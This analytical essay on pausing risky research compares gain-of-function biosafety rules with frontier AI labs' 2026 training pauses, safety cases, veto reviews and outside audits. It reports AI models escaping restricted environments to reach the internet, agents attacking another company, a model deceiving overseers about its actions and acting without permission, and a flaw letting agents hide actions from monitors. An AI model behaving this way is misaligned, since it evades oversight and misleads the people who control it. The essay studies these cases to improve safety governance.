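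Experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million, even though biologists had records of laboratory accidents and natural pandemics to work from. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that a laboratory infection would spread to other people far less often than once in 33 billion years.

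In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Experts had not agreed on the probability of harm, and officials wanted time to assess the risks properly. Option value supports this kind of pause. The National Institutes of Health later let some of the affected projects continue.

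The consultancy Gryphon Scientific then wrote a roughly 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment. It had too little evidence about human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute risk of a pandemic, so it mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones. This avoided part of the dispute, because an assessor can show that a change would make an accident much worse without knowing exactly how often accidents happen. But the comparison doesn't establish whether the risk from the natural virus was acceptable. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

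The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of proposals that could produce a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks, that no safer method would work as well, and that the laboratory could do the work safely. They also had to find the research ethically justifiable, which the policy treated as a separate requirement from the risk analysis.

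The rules have changed twice since then. A broader policy announced in 2024 was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, a deadline they missed. His executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was written. Under the order, institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The 2014 pause also lasted far longer than a training delay of a few weeks. AI researchers who want a temporary halt should expect the review to take longer than promised.

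Federal funding rules don't directly bind private laboratories that pay for their own work, so a similar rule for AI would miss most frontier training. But biologists sometimes stop risky work without a funding agency forcing them to. Nielsen describes how scientists working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, publicly abandoned the work. They feared that immune systems wouldn't recognise the bacteria. Those scientists weren't giving up a product that already earned billions of dollars, as AI companies would be.

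### How a dangerous ability triggers safeguards

Frontier developers have their own version of this review, based on what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In an early comparison of three companies' policies, METR found that each linked dangerous abilities to required safeguards and provided for halting development and deployment if the safeguards were inadequate.

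Suppose a company's policy requires much stronger protection for any model able to break into well-defended computer systems. The company tests its models during training and before release, trying to bring out their full abilities, because a model that performs badly on a careless test may still be dangerous. If a model has this ability, the policy requires the company to take steps such as restricting access or strengthening monitoring, and to stop if those steps aren't good enough.

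Testing a model against a capability threshold is easier than estimating the probability of extinction, since a company can check whether the model completes a difficult hacking task. But the test only shows what the model could do, on its own or if somebody misused it, so the company still has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company can also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

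Senior people inside the companies make most of these judgements. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes the arrangements at the three largest developers. At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind uses several internal councils. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee.

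### The decisions of 2026

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It acted on two main pieces of evidence, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026): its agents had attacked another company in July, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold, a level of hacking ability that its safety policy treats as especially dangerous. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

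OpenAI itself decided to pause, and its reason was largely practical. It said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing risks, and that it needed time to meet them. In September it cited the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work that would "pose an unacceptable safety risk". Calling a risk unacceptable is a moral judgement, but OpenAI supported it with technical evidence and didn't appeal to the public's right to refuse.

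The pause led OpenAI to extend automatic monitoring to much more of its models' activity, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rightly makes pausing the default when staff are uncertain. Even so, a model could act for about an hour before anyone intervened, which might be too long if it could copy itself elsewhere in minutes.

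In the same month, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had also got into outside systems during tests, so the evidence again came from incidents. Anthropic presented the pause as part of improving its alignment and security work.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted research systems, and they found several, including previously unknown software flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that some of these flaws let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, cut off internet access during training and resumed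 on 1 October.

The company decided both when to stop and when it had done enough to continue. It had reasonably good evidence for restarting, since it had tried to break its own defences and fixed what it found. But those tests also showed that the August improvements had left serious weaknesses. Since the company found several unknown flaws in 11 days, it should suspect that it missed others.

OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

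The reasons were practical and partly commercial. Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Safety and profit sometimes favor the same choice, which is reassuring, but it means we can learn little from this case about what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and its safety staff feared. The company also gave up only this release, and hoped to train the same underlying model further.

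OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described the training pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as ways of "pacing" the company's work until it could meet its safety standards. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave.

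Each of these pauses followed a failure that someone had already noticed. Pausing was much better than carrying on, but these cases are weak evidence of how the companies would handle a danger that gives no warning. They also fit Cappelen and colleagues' argument uncomfortably well, because the companies adopted new precautions in response to early failures.

### Safety cases before training

In a *safety case*, the developer argues that a system is safe before using it, which reverses the usual order. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

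On 28 September OpenAI went further and proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these would ideally be full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It says developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways as they become more capable.

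A safety case for a new training run might claim that the run won't lead to a catastrophe and support this with three claims: training makes the model unlikely to attempt anything dangerous, the restricted environment will contain it if it does, and monitors will alert someone in time to stop it if containment fails. The team approving the run would need evidence for each claim, such as a record of failed escape attempts, and would have to show that one mistake couldn't defeat all three protections.

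卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* explains how, under its guidelines, OpenAI would decide whether to approve a training run based on the argument that it is safe. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new security flaw undermines the safety argument, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

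The veto is a good way to stop one over-optimistic group from going ahead alone. Suppose three reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging a run. All three would approve a dangerous run only one time in 1,000, but at least one would veto a safe run about 27% of the time. These mistaken vetoes seem acceptable when approving a dangerous run could do irreversible harm and a rejected team can improve its case and apply again.

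The reviewers won't be independent. They read the same documents, work for the same company and know what a delay will cost it, so they may all make the same mistake. The dissenting report should help, provided its author's career doesn't suffer when the objections cost the company money.

A safety case also needs someone to decide what "acceptably safe" means. The guidelines specify who may veto a run, but reviewers need a limit to apply and a reason why the people exposed to the danger should accept it. The gain-of-function rules at least made ethical justification a separate condition.

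It isn't clear how soon OpenAI put the proposal into practice. The company said it was still introducing the guidelines internally, and it resumed its most advanced training three days after publishing them. Reports of the restart describe tests and repairs rather than a completed safety case. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases.

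OpenAI has since suggested applying a similar rule to the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI says it wants shared checks both for safety and because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or what would count as passing, which would determine whether any particular run stopped.

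### Who checks the developer's judgement

Outside evaluators have found problems that OpenAI had missed or hadn't fixed. In a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). This matters for a safety case because a team that didn't know about the weakness would have trusted its monitoring too much.

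OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. They hadn't verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. The evaluators could inform the company's decision and tell the public what they had found, but OpenAI didn't have to wait for them. They would protect the public much more if they could stop the work from going ahead.

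Evaluators also depend on the developer for access. If a developer can choose its evaluators, limit what they see or decide not to invite them back, the evaluators have a reason to soften their criticism. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's would help, as would OpenAI's guideline that auditors should be able to check the evidence behind a safety case, but neither gives evaluators a veto.

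Laws have begun to make outside checks less dependent on companies' goodwill. In September California's governor signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, creating a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Shared standards would make it harder for a company to choose an easy test, but a body run by the companies would have the same conflict of interest on a larger scale.

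In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says its assessment process covers released models and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. But the incidents that led to the pauses happened during testing and training, so an auditor who arrives only when a model is ready for release would be too late to prevent that kind of escape.

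An audit during training could establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the monitors worked and whether anyone had overruled a veto. This would make the company's assurances much easier to trust. But the company could still take any risk its own rules allowed, unless the law also set a limit or gave someone outside the company the power to refuse.
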